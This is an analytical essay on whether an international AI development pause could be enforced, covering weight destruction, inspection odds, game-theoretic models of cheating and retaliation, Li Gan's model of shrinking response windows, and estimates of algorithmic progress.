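In September 2026, shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, a proposal for an AI pause went further than stopping new training. It called for governments to set the limit by breakout time, which is how long an actor would need to reach the forbidden capability once it started breaking the pause, and to aim for at least two to three years. According to the proposal, the best existing models already speed up the development of their successors so much that a freeze at the current level would leave violators too close to that capability. It therefore favoured destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and the newest Mythos and Fable models, which would set back their owners and competitors who rely on distilling them.

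The proposal recognises that destroying the leading weights cannot set anyone back further than the best open-weight model. It estimated that open models were six to eight months behind, and Epoch AI's general estimate is four to six. By either estimate, destroying the weights would remove less than a year of progress at the recent pace. A violator might need longer than that to repeat the work if governments also limited compute, as the proposal recommends.

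The proposal also covers failures during the pause. If a more efficient algorithm leaked, the authority in charge could order the destruction of the most capable permitted model and fall back to a weaker one. If someone published an open-weight model above the limit, the authority could no longer restrict that model, so it would reduce the amount of compute that any one organisation could hold.

Inspectors would find it difficult to verify that a model's weights had been destroyed, because weights are easy to copy. A company can show that it has wiped a disk, but it cannot easily prove that no other copy exists. It would still have its training data, its code and the people who built the model, and with enough compute it could build the model again.

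Wrongly deciding to destroy a model's weights is less permanent than wrongly deciding to release them. If the pause turned out to be unnecessary, the company could spend the money and time to train the model again. But the easier a model is to rebuild, the less time destroying it gains. Destroying weights would therefore work best alongside strict limits on compute, and before open models catch up.

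### Development takes many steps

Developing a frontier model takes thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity, specialist staff and months of work, so it is not really a single act. On this view, the asymmetry between restraint and development is reversed, because a secret project has to avoid detection at every stage and an inspector has to find it only once.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues rely on this argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They propose banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and requiring approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could hold more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Governments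 would look for hidden chips through supply chains, electricity use, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers.

The arithmetic of repeated chances, which counted against a pause when many actors could breach it, helps the inspectors here. If a secret project has to pass k independent checks, each with a probability d of catching it, then

chance of escaping detection = (1 − d)^k

If ten checks each have a 20 per cent chance of detecting the project, it has about an 11 per cent chance of escaping them all. Mediocre inspections can therefore be effective if enough of them take place before the project finishes.

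The result depends heavily on the checks being independent. A state that can hide a data centre from one inspection, for example inside a military base, may be able to hide it from all of them. If half of all breachers could hide completely and the other half faced the same ten checks, the average chance of escape would be about 55 per cent. Relying on several kinds of evidence, as Scher and colleagues propose, is sensible because a hidden building may still use a noticeable amount of electricity and its staff may still talk.

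The asymmetry also returns if there are many attempts. If each attempt has an 11 per cent chance of escaping detection, there is about a 90 per cent chance that at least one of 20 will escape. Inspectors have to detect every project at least once, and detection helps only if somebody stops the project in time.

A developer can breach a pause without repeating the whole development process. Starting from published or stolen weights lets it skip the most expensive training, and better algorithms can reduce the number of chips needed for the rest. Scher and colleagues accept that better algorithms could keep improving AI even if governments stopped large training runs, so they would restrict that research too and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. But a few researchers working on an idea are much harder to detect than a data center.

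The objection is therefore strong against the claim that building a new frontier model from scratch is a single act, but much weaker against the same claim about releasing a finished model, which one person with the weights and an internet connection can do. Inspectors have months to find a large training run, but they may have nothing to inspect between a decision to publish a model and the first download. A pause that allows companies to keep powerful models therefore also depends on how well they guard the weights.

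### Could people forget how to build it?

If development takes skill as well as information, a society might lose the ability to do it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that this could happen to nuclear weapons. From the history of weapons programmes and the recollections of designers, they concluded that designing a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and pass on by working together, and much of which they never write down. In their view, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented if design stopped and the existing designers had no successors. A country could still build them again, but it would have to rediscover part of the craft.

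MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence included the slow spread of the bomb. Soviet scientists had a stolen description of the American plutonium bomb and knew that it worked, but they still took about as long as the Manhattan Project to build one. MacKenzie and Spinardi also thought that a ban on nuclear tests could erode the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, even without full disarmament. They expected this loss to take roughly a working lifetime, far longer than most proposed AI pauses.

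Part of the argument applies to AI. Training a frontier model takes practical judgment about data, failed runs and the behaviour of thousands of chips working together. Making advanced chips depends even more on a few specialised organisations. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips. It makes about 60 of the machines a year and sells them for $200 million to $400 million each. If the advanced chip industry closed for a generation, people would have to rediscover slowly how to rebuild it, much as MacKenzie and Spinardi expected for the bomb. But the closure would also cut off the supply of these chips for uses other than AI.

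The argument fails for models that already exist. Unlike warheads, which need maintenance by people who understand them, model weights do not decay, and people can copy them and run them without knowing how to train them. Existing models can also help with coding and AI research, so they may supply some of the expertise that a new generation of developers would otherwise lack. The September proposal to destroy weights rests partly on that concern.

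Engineers would also keep many of their skills by doing permitted work. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, people could still use existing models and train small ones without approval. A pause could more plausibly prevent people from learning how to train models beyond the current frontier, because nobody has that knowledge yet and so none of it would have to be forgotten.

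## Can the threat of retaliation hold a pause together?

No international court or police force can punish a country for breaking an AI pause, but its rivals can, most simply by resuming their own work. If countries expect to deal with each other for many years, fear of that response may be enough to keep each of them in the pause.

Suppose two countries each get 3 a year while both keep a pause and 1 a year while both race. If one breaches the pause while the other keeps it, the one that breaches gets 5 that year and the other gets nothing. If they dealt with each other for only one year, they would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by breaching whether or not the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3.

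If the pause has no fixed end, each country can threaten to race for ever after any breach. A breach then gains the breacher 2 in the first year and costs it 2 in every later year. How much the later losses count depends on δ (delta), the weight a country puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. With a δ of 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 now if it comes next year and 0.81 if it comes the year after. The pause holds if the later losses at least match the first gain:

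2 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) ≥ 2

This is true when δ is at least 0.5. The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that players who care enough about the future can keep up cooperation that none of them would choose in a single round.

Doubt about whether a pause will last lowers δ, just as impatience does. A government that values next year's payoff at 95 per cent of this year's, but sees only an 80 per cent chance that the pause will last until then, has a δ of 0.76. If both countries know which year will be the last, neither can punish a breach in that year, so both will breach. They then have nothing to lose by breaching the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. The pause therefore fails from the start, unless a breach would also damage other dealings between them.

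Laboratory evidence supports the basic theory. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared how people played prisoner's dilemmas when chance decided whether another round followed and when the number of rounds was fixed. The prospect of further rounds significantly reduced opportunism, and the size of the effect closely matched the theory's predictions. In these games, however, neither player could eliminate the other.

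The punishment does not have to last forever. In the example, racing for three years and then returning to the pause is enough if δ is at least 0.54, and racing for two years is enough if δ is at least 0.62. One year is never enough. A limited punishment is useful when countries might wrongly accuse each other, because one mistake does not end the pause permanently. But two years of racing would leave both countries with more capable models, so the restored pause would start closer to the danger it was meant to avoid.

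### When one breach ends the game

In the example, the breacher always faces punishment. Suppose instead that a breach has a probability q of being decisive, in which case the breacher keeps 5 a year for good and its rival can do nothing about it. The condition for the pause to hold becomes

δ × (1 − q) ≥ 0.5

A 10 per cent chance that a breach is decisive raises the δ needed to sustain the pause from 0.5 to 0.56. A 25 per cent chance raises it to 0.67, and a 40 per cent chance to 0.83. From 50 per cent on, no amount of patience is enough. At 50 per cent, the breacher gains 2 in the first year and loses nothing afterwards, because it then expects 3 a year (an even mix of 5 and 1), the same as under the pause.

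The claim that restraint must succeed every year and development only once is strongest when a breach is decisive, because there are then no later rounds in which to retaliate. Fearon makes the same point in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other, and the prospect of meeting again does not help, because the one who trusts wrongly may be dead.

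Valuing the future more can even make a country more likely to break a pause. Suppose a breach is certain to be decisive but brings a one-off loss of 10 from sanctions or fighting, while winning is worth an extra 2 a year for ever. Those yearly gains are worth a total of 4 to a country with a δ of 0.5, which will keep the pause, and 20 to a country with a δ of 0.9, which will break it.

Economists have found this reversal in models of conflict. In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) showed that conflict can waste more when the parties value the future more highly. In *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) showed that well-informed rivals may go to war because doing better today means doing better tomorrow, and that war becomes more likely as the future becomes more important.

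Real situations may rarely be this extreme. Fearon points out that European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but they did not conclude that one side would attack no matter how they settled their disputes. They had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other causes of war worse, by leaving fewer agreements that both sides would keep.

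### Detection and shared danger

Early detection lowers q, because it gives other countries time to respond before a breach becomes decisive. Suppose a breach is decisive only if it stays hidden for a year, and inspectors have the same chance of finding it every month. If that chance is 5 per cent, the breach has a 54 per cent chance of staying hidden, and the pause fails however patient the countries are. If the chance is 10 per cent, the breach stays hidden only 28 per cent of the time, and a δ of 0.70 is enough to sustain the pause. Modest improvements in inspection can therefore save a pause, provided that other countries act on what inspectors find and can still catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* argues that the time they have to do so may shrink as computing power grows.

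Countries could also make the response to a breach faster. Carlsmith suggests that an agreement might require them to build approved data centres in places that others could attack if cooperation broke down. An attack can stop a breach sooner than other countries can overtake the violator by resuming the race, but it could also start a war between great powers.

Shared danger also helps, by making the prize less attractive. Suppose a breach is certain to be decisive but carries a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe at the end of the first year that leaves everyone with nothing from then on. From the second year, the breacher expects 2.5 a year, less than the 3 that the pause yields. Compared with keeping the pause, it gains 2 in the first year and loses 0.5 in every later year, so the pause holds if δ is at least 0.8. If the catastrophe would strike in the first year instead, a breach would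 yield an expected 2.5 a year from the start, and no country that believed this would breach.

The danger has to be large for this to work. In the example, a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe or less leaves the breacher with at least 3 a year, so no amount of patience would deter a breach. This assumes that catastrophe counts as 0, no worse than a year of pausing while the rival races. If a country counted it as a loss of 10 a year, a risk above about 13 per cent could deter it.

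Danger and detection also reinforce each other. If a breach has a 50% chance of being decisive, and a decisive breach has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, the pause can hold with a δ of about 0.62. Without the risk of catastrophe, no δ would be high enough.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

If the shared danger is great enough, a country may not want to break a pause even if nobody could punish it. Carlsmith described this situation in March 2026 as a stag hunt in which the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does and 10 per cent if neither rushes.

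Whether those risks produce a stag hunt also depends on how much each country dislikes the idea of the other winning. Carlsmith says only that mutual restraint would lead to a world order somewhere between one that the country leads and one that its rival leads. Suppose a country values its own leadership at 1, its rival's at 0.5, a shared order at 0.75 and extinction at 0. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. Multiplying each value by the chance of survival gives the country's expected payoffs:

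| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| Country rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Each country does best by matching its rival, so this is a stag hunt. The outcome is stable if both hold back or if both rush, and both sides prefer the outcome where both hold back.

If the country instead thought a world led by its rival was as bad as extinction, the shared order would be worth only 0.5. Holding back together would then be worth 0.45 and rushing alone 0.5, so rushing would be best whatever the rival did. With the same risks, the game would now be a prisoner's dilemma. On these figures, that happens when the country values its rival's leadership at less than about 0.11, roughly a ninth of the value it puts on its own. To keep a pause, rivals who fear each other that much would need inspections and penalties as well as a shared fear of AI.

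Carlsmith also describes a more hopeful case. Two reckless projects may be more dangerous than one, since either could go wrong. In the table, if the risk of extinction rose above about 73 per cent when both countries rushed, each would prefer to hold back even if its rival rushed, and mutual restraint would be the only stable outcome.

Carlsmith's warning that actors who deny the danger will rush regardless also holds on these values, since such an actor would get 1 from rushing alone and 0.75 from mutual restraint. It would not even want an agreement, because it thinks a world where everyone races is no worse than one where everyone holds back. It is especially hard to deter if its rival is very afraid of a race. A country that thinks a joint race would almost certainly kill everyone would be reluctant to race in reply, so its threat to do so is not very credible. It would need some other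 threat, such as sanctions or an attack on data centres.

Where coordination is the only problem, it may be easy to solve. Fearon thinks communication should resolve a stag hunt, and he finds it far-fetched that two or three states would fail to reach the better outcome. An AI pause is harder because the parties may not know which game they are in. Each would have to judge from the outside how much the other fears AI and how much it fears losing.

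Carlsmith also doubts that a stag hunt over large training runs would remove the incentive to race elsewhere. Because research on algorithms is so hard to check, each country might continue it in secret, expecting the other to do the same, even if both believed it was dangerous.

### When power is about to shift

Political scientists study a similar problem as a cause of war. War destroys things, so two states could usually do better by dividing what they are fighting over. They may still fight if they cannot commit to the bargain.

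Fearon shows that war can break out even when neither side hides anything, if one of them is about to become much stronger. The rising state may promise to be moderate, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is strong. The declining state may therefore attack now to avoid the terms it would have to accept later, even if it never expects its rival to invade. Fearon cites Germany in 1914, whose leaders accepted a serious risk of war partly because they feared the growth of Russian power.

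Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a condition for when this happens. If war would destroy a fraction d of what is at stake, and both states are very patient, the declining state prefers to fight when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than

d / (1 − d)

If war would destroy a tenth of the stakes, a rise of about 11 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy a fifth, the rise must exceed 25 points, and if it would destroy half, no rise is large enough. This is somewhat reassuring about nuclear powers, for whom war would be extremely destructive. But sabotaging a data centre would be much less destructive than a war, so a smaller shift might provoke it.

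The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. In Powell's model, states can adjust their bargain as power changes, so ten small shifts need not cause a war even if one large shift would. A country that slowly pulls ahead in AI is therefore less likely to provoke an attack than one about to cross a threshold beyond which nobody could catch up. A pause that holds prevents both kinds of shift, but the discovery of a secret project could convince a rival that it had little time to act.

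In Tingley's experiment, players bargained as power shifted between them, and they could choose a costly war. War became more likely as the chance of further rounds increased, because a player who expected to be weaker later had more to lose from waiting. In Dal Bó's experiment, a longer future made people more cooperative. The effect of a longer future therefore seems to depend on whether the players' strength stays the same.

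*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) accept that AI may never give the United States such a large advantage, but argue that its adversaries might take extreme preventive action if they believed it would. They suggest that the United States could reduce the danger by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. By Fearon's reasoning, a promise alone would not be enough, because the United States could break it after gaining the advantage. It would have to give up something in advance that it could not easily take back.

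Fearon notes that a rising state may benefit from giving away some of its new strength to avoid an attack. European powers did something similar when a state that gained territory let others make compensating gains. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* tentatively proposes an equivalent for AI, in which American and Chinese firms work so closely together that neither country reaches superintelligence alone. Carlsmith expects the country in the lead to resist sharing its most sensitive methods, because it would not regain its advantage if cooperation later broke down.

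Powell also describes a route to war that needs no shift in power. A state may attack because deterring a threat forever costs more than the expected cost of trying to eliminate it. For a country with a δ of 0.95, spending 1 a year forever on watching a rival and staying ready to respond costs as much as spending 20 today, so it might prefer to end the threat if it could do so for less than 20. A pause that relied on expensive vigilance would therefore give its members a reason to try to end the threat permanently instead. Cheaper monitoring would make both a breach and an attack less attractive.

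### If nobody can know what the rival will do

Sceptics reply that these calculations are unusable because a country cannot know how likely its rival is to cheat. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that a country could rationally pause only if it were confident that this probability was very close to zero, and that nobody could establish this in time to matter. On this view, governments that paused would be betting their sovereignty on a probability they could not know.

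A country may be unable to know the chance that its rival will hold back, but it does not always need to be very confident. With the payoffs in the table, holding back is the better choice if that chance is at least 46 per cent, so a government that could only place it between 50 and 95 per cent would still know to hold back. The required confidence rises as the rivalry becomes more bitter. If the country valued its rival's leadership at 0.2 instead of 0.5, and a shared order at 0.6, it would need to be about 84 per cent confident.

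Minimax regret, the post's own rule for choosing under uncertainty, also gives mixed results. With the payoffs in the table, holding back could leave a country at most 0.15 worse off than the best choice in hindsight, and rushing at most 0.175, so the rule favours the pause. If the country valued its rival's leadership at 0.2, the figures would be 0.21 and 0.04, and the rule would favour rushing. Including the danger of catastrophe can reverse the post's result, but only if the country does not fear its rival's victory too much.

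The argument is stronger about what happens after cheating begins. Every advance a cheating country makes reduces the work left to reach the decisive threshold, so the temptation to continue grows. A low estimate of the chance that a rival will start cheating is therefore weak evidence that it would stop once it had started.

Inspectors need to find enough evidence to keep each government confident that its rival will comply, but they don't have to prove that the rival will never cheat. That confidence only has to stay above the level at which the government would rather hold back, whether that is 46 or 84 per cent. Inspectors have to do this again after every change of leadership.

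## Does a pause get harder to hold the longer it lasts?

Governments that pause have to be able to catch a cheating rival in time, and this can become harder every year even if nobody cheats. Countries that stop training more powerful models may keep buying chips, and researchers may keep finding ways to train models with less compute. A country that would have needed a year to secretly train a more powerful model when the pause began might need only six months two years later.

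The economist Li Gan studies this question in *Agreements Have a Clock* with a model of two countries, a leader and a follower, that both stop developing more capable AI.

### How a follower catches up

In the model, the follower progresses partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means picking up knowledge the leader has developed. Suppose the leader is 100 points ahead on a capability scale when it stops. The follower gains 3.4 points a month from its own research, and diffusion closes 13 per cent of the remaining gap each month. At first it gains 16.4 points a month, and at that rate it would close the gap in about six months. But as the gap narrows, the follower has less to learn from the leader. After six months it is still 32 points behind and gaining only about 7.5 points a month. Because its gains keep shrinking, it needs roughly another six months to catch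 up.

If G is the gap when the leader stops, a is the follower's monthly gain from its own research and δ is the diffusion rate (the share of the remaining gap that closes each month), the catch-up time is

T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This δ has nothing to do with the weight a country puts on next year's payoff, for which game theorists use the same letter.

A leader with a six-month lead could therefore pause for about 12 months before the follower caught up. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They imply that the follower initially gets about 80 per cent of its progress from the leader.

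Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, and that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. If the follower secretly resumed work after one year, its research would be twice as fast as at the start of the pause, and after two years it would be four times as fast. In the example, its monthly gain would rise from 3.4 points to 6.8 and then 13.6, and the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about 8 and then 5. The full model, in which better AI also speeds up research, gives catch-up times of 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two.

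Both countries have kept the pause, and the gap between their models is the same as on the first day, so a government that judged its safety by the size of its lead would not notice that the follower could now catch up faster. Diffusion slows the fall in catch-up time because it does not depend on the follower's compute. With diffusion, catch-up time falls by 52 per cent in two years. If the follower relied only on its own research, it would fall by 72 per cent.

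### When monitoring costs more than the pause is worth

The response window is the time other countries have to detect a breach and respond before it becomes decisive. For a breach by the follower, Gan calculates this as the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart work. If the leader could restart at once, its response window would be 12 months at the start of the pause and 5.7 months after two years.

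Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time, while the one left waiting gets 0.6. If inspectors do find the breach in time, the other country restarts and both end up with 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because 1.0 is better than 0.6. To deter a breach, inspectors need at least about a 32 per cent chance of catching it in time, the point at which cheating and complying have the same expected payoff.

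With a shorter window, inspectors have to work faster to have the same 32 per cent chance of discovering a breach within that window. If the window is 12 months, they can take 31 months on average to discover a continuing breach. If it is 5.7 months, they have to average 15 months, which takes about twice as much monitoring.

Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains by pausing instead of racing, which is 1.5. The pause can therefore hold only if

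0.383 / w ≤ 1.5 / 27

where w is the response window in months. The left side is the monthly rate of detection that inspectors need for a 32 per cent chance of catching a breach within the window. The right side is the highest rate that either country would pay for, since Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 times that rate. The two sides are equal when w is 6.9 months, and the window shrinks to that length 18.9 months into the pause.

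At month 18, the pause is worth 1.04 to each country after paying for inspections, just above the 1.0 it would get from racing. At month 24, the pause is worth only 0.70, so both countries would rather race, even though inspectors could still deter cheating if somebody paid them. A pause may collapse before month 18.9, because racing is always stable if each country expects the other to race.

Deterrence on these terms also gives only weak protection. With a 32 per cent chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring, which even at the start would cost more than three times what either country gains from the pause.

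### How firm the dates are

For each change to one of the model's assumptions, the table gives the last month in which both countries would be willing to keep the pause.

| Case | Last month |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Two equal countries, where a lead worth 12 months of work is decisive | 12.4 |
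| Two countries with equal compute, one of them six months behind | Never |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

The 31.8 months in the table is close to the full 36 months that Gan sets for the pause. A breach begun after 31.8 months could not succeed before the planned restart. A five-year pause, such as the one in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, would have to hold for much longer than in any of these cases.

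These dates depend partly on the values the model assigns to survival and to control over AI, and Gan says that no evidence guides those values. If the leader expected to win 55 per cent of that control in a race, instead of half, the follower would gain less from pausing and the agreement would fail after 10.8 months.

The payoffs are also based on a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, while the scenario behind the rest of the model uses 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, the leader would at first be too afraid of a race to restart development if it caught the follower cheating, so its threat to restart would not deter the follower. Safety research during the pause would gradually make a race more survivable, so the threat would become credible and the agreement could hold from about month 6 to month 10.

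The definition of a decisive breach matters even more. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen model, but the leader is still first to reach the end of the scenario, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The follower is slower because once it is ahead it has nobody to learn from, and its own research is only about 13 per cent as fast as the leader's. The shrinking window is therefore dangerous only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it against the leader. This is less reassuring for two countries of nearly equal strength.

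Gan models a single decision about the pause, not repeated renewals. Parties that expect to deal with each other again could find it easier to cooperate, as they do in repeated games.

The direction of change is much more certain than the dates. If AI takes twice as long to get through the scenario, the baseline moves only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. Any response window the countries have shrinks as long as compute keeps growing. If compute stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time in the model would no longer shrink, and it would be longer than 12 months from the start, because the 12-month figure assumes that compute grows during the catch-up.

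### Why a fixed compute limit gets weaker

Gan's two countries stop both training and capabilities research, so their window shrinks only because they have more chips. If researchers kept finding better algorithms and training data, developers could reach a given capability with less compute, and a fixed limit on compute would permit more capable models each year.

The standard estimate, from data for 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third every year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a similar rate for running models, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post.

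Two studies from December 2025 put the rate higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale and compared them with training compute. Its central estimate was sixfold a year, with a plausible range from no improvement to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues also work. For each level of capability, it looked at the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The result was 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the levels were combined. The forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

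These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2012 to 2023 data cover only the first stage of training, while MIRI's figure includes later stages. MIRI's figure also measures how few resources a developer needs to match a capability that somebody else has already reached. That applies to a violator trying to equal the best existing models, but one trying to surpass them would have no better model to imitate. The review in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

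Governments would have to lower a compute limit as fast as the compute needed to reach a given capability falls, to keep the best model trainable under the limit at the same level of capability.

| Yearly improvement | Source | Cut needed over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Standard estimate, 2012 to 2023 | 243-fold |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | About 7,800-fold |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 100,000-fold |
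| 20-fold | MIRI | 3.2 million-fold |

These cuts would soon reach small projects. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and would leave training below 10²² FLOP unregulated. The limit would have to fall to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years if the compute needed fell threefold a year, and in two years if it fell tenfold a year. At threefold a year, their allowance of 16 unmonitored H100 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues accept that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they also want to restrict research on algorithms.

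### Would algorithms improve as fast during a pause?

All these rates come from years without a pause, when developers kept using more compute. Some improvements help more in larger training runs. In an experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Part of the measured progress may therefore be the growing benefit of a few old ideas, and that benefit would stop growing if training runs stopped getting larger.

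New ideas may also need large experiments. Researchers at the University of Chicago report in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. According to Epoch AI, better data explains much of the rest of the progress. AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, and would have less reason to spend so much during a pause.

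But progress would probably not stop. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would raise capability by about 0.3 points a year on their scale if developers' compute stayed constant, which is more than half the 0.55 points a year that the best models have gained in recent years. The 0.3 estimate also comes from years without a pause, though, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5.

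Progress can also come in jumps. According to Scher and colleagues, the transformer alone saved about as much compute as two ordinary years of progress, and inspectors might have little notice of another such advance. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, considers a more extreme possibility, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster. If that can happen, limits on hardware would do little to stop it. Epoch AI thinks such acceleration is plausible but uncertain, partly because the need for larger training runs might hold it back.

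Governments would therefore have to lower a compute limit without knowing the right rate. They could test the best models trained within the limit, and lower the limit faster if those models kept improving. These tests would detect only the methods that people used openly, since a country that had secretly found a better algorithm would have no reason to reveal it in a permitted model.

### What happens to the chips and ideas that pile up?

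During a pause, developers may accumulate chips they cannot use for training and ideas they cannot test. This stock is called an overhang, and many critics of a pause worry that developers would use all of it as soon as the pause ended.

In Gan's model, the leader takes 18 months without a pause to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The same progress would take about 11 months after a one-year pause, 6.5 months after a two-year pause and 3.6 months after a three-year pause. The three-year pause would therefore delay AI that surpasses human scientists by less than 22 months, and the leader would make that progress five times as fast.

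The critics argue that this speed is dangerous because developers learn to control AI by watching how each slightly better model behaves and correcting its mistakes. They also point out that the computing power available for a given price doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, hardware would become 16 times cheaper during a ten-year pause on training that did not cover chips. Lifting the pause in stages would help, but the compute that developers could legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause.

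Defenders of a pause can reply that developers would enter those 3.6 months with three more years of safety research. In Gan's model this research matters far more than the speed, since a three-year pause that both countries keep cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 2.3 per cent. But the model cannot settle the dispute, because it mostly leaves out the critics' main concern, the danger of fast progress. It counts danger for each month that a powerful system exists and for each step up in capability, so faster progress adds danger only by leaving less time for safety research between steps.

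The size of the overhang is also uncertain. Chips pile up only if companies keep buying them, and companies might buy fewer if they could not use them to train better models. Gan treats the growth of compute as given but acknowledges that a pause could change it. If major advances need large experiments, developers would end a pause with many untested ideas and would still have to find out which ones worked.

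Governments could prevent a jump by releasing the compute slowly, but this looks difficult in the model. After three years of doubling every six months, developers would have 64 times as much compute as at the start. To restore the original 18-month pace, governments would at first have to limit developers to a sixty-fourth of the research compute they would otherwise use. Ending a pause safely would thus require governments to enforce another restraint, with far more idle chips to guard.

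### Setting the limit by breakout time

The September 2026 proposal to define a pause by its breakout time addresses these problems. The idea comes from the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The forbidden capabilities would be AI that improves itself without human help and AI that lets people carry out mass-casualty attacks, such as biological ones. Governments would decide how far everyone must stay from those capabilities and choose which models and chips to permit accordingly.

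Under this rule, governments could loosen one limit if they tightened the other. For example, allowing GPT-6 and a certain number of chips per organisation might give about the same breakout time as allowing a somewhat weaker model and twice as many chips. Governments could also tighten either limit if a better algorithm leaked.

The target of two to three years is mainly a margin for error, because any estimate could be badly wrong. The writer would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months. The writer wants at least one real year because governments and international bodies react slowly, and many hold their top-level meetings only once a year.

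Even a three-year breakout time would fall below the one-year minimum within three years if governments left the limits unchanged and a violator's research speed doubled every year, as in Gan's model. Work that would take 36 months at the start would take about 26 months a year later, 18 after two years and 11 after three, even without better algorithms. A fixed limit therefore gives less protection over time, and a government that wants to keep the same protection has to keep deciding to tighten it. Lawmakers could instead write a schedule of cuts into the agreement, so that keeping the limit where it was would take a new decision.

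The main weakness of the proposal is that nobody can measure breakout time in AI. Inspectors in Iran could weigh enriched uranium, and each extra kilogram took about the same amount of work. In AI, by the proposal's own reasoning, each step takes less time than the one before. Estimates of algorithmic progress alone differ by a factor of 20 or more, so countries that wanted a looser pause could always find an expert to support them. A limit on the number of chips would be harder to reinterpret, though its details would be easier to dispute.

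### What could buy more time

Limiting chip production would act directly on the main cause of the shrinking window in Gan's model. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would lengthen its catch-up time at the start of the pause from 12 months to 13.3, and the benefit would grow as the pause went on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments shut down existing AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for a breach. But they decided against such a shutdown because people would lose the safe uses of current AI. A government that closed chip factories would also face pressure every year to reopen them.

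Restricting research on algorithms would help keep a compute limit from weakening. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, which would make them easier for governments to track. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. But a researcher might still think of a better method while doing permitted work.

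Tighter security at the leader's laboratories would slow the follower too. Halving diffusion would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, a larger gain than halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would bring. The leader would have to keep its methods secret from the follower while letting the follower's inspectors check its data centres.

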